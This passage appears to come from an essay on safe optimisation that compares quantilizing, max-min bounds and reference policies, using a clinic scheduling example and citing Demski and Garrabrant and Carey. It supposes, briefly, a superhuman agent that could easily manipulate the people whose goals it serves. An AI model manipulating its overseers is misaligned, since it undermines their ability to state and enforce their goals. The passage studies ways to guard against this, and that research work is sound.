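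Demski and Garrabrant describe a harder version, in which the agent is more intelligent than the people whose goals it is supposed to respect. Those people may be easy to manipulate, and the concepts they use to state their goals may not fit the world as the agent understands it. They would then have trouble describing the options that their ambiguity set needs to cover.

The best reply is that a rough bound on the error is easier to state than a correct objective. A bound only has to be large enough, whereas an objective has to rank correctly every option the search might reach. A manager who is unsure can also choose a larger bound and accept a lower expected score. In Carey's version of quantilizing, for example, the manager has to supply only one number, the average hidden cost of ordinary days. In the clinic's case, the manager could underestimate that number by more than half without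 making patients worse off than before.

But a bound can also be wrong in kind. The clinic assumed a correlation between the count and health that had the wrong sign, so even the max-min policy made patients worse off. A correlation, or a weight on rival utilities, is no easier to judge than the objective itself, because nothing in the manager's experience corresponds to it. The manager can much more easily defend the claim that ordinary days are acceptable.

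The regress also depends on the same people making every choice, which needn't be the case. The receptionists didn't write V1, and their reluctance to run timetable A may reflect knowledge about patients' health that the managers never wrote down. Unlike a list of utilities, a reference policy can bring in other people's knowledge even when nobody can put it into words. When nobody has done a task before, however, there are no habits to draw on, and the designers have to rely on what they thought to include.
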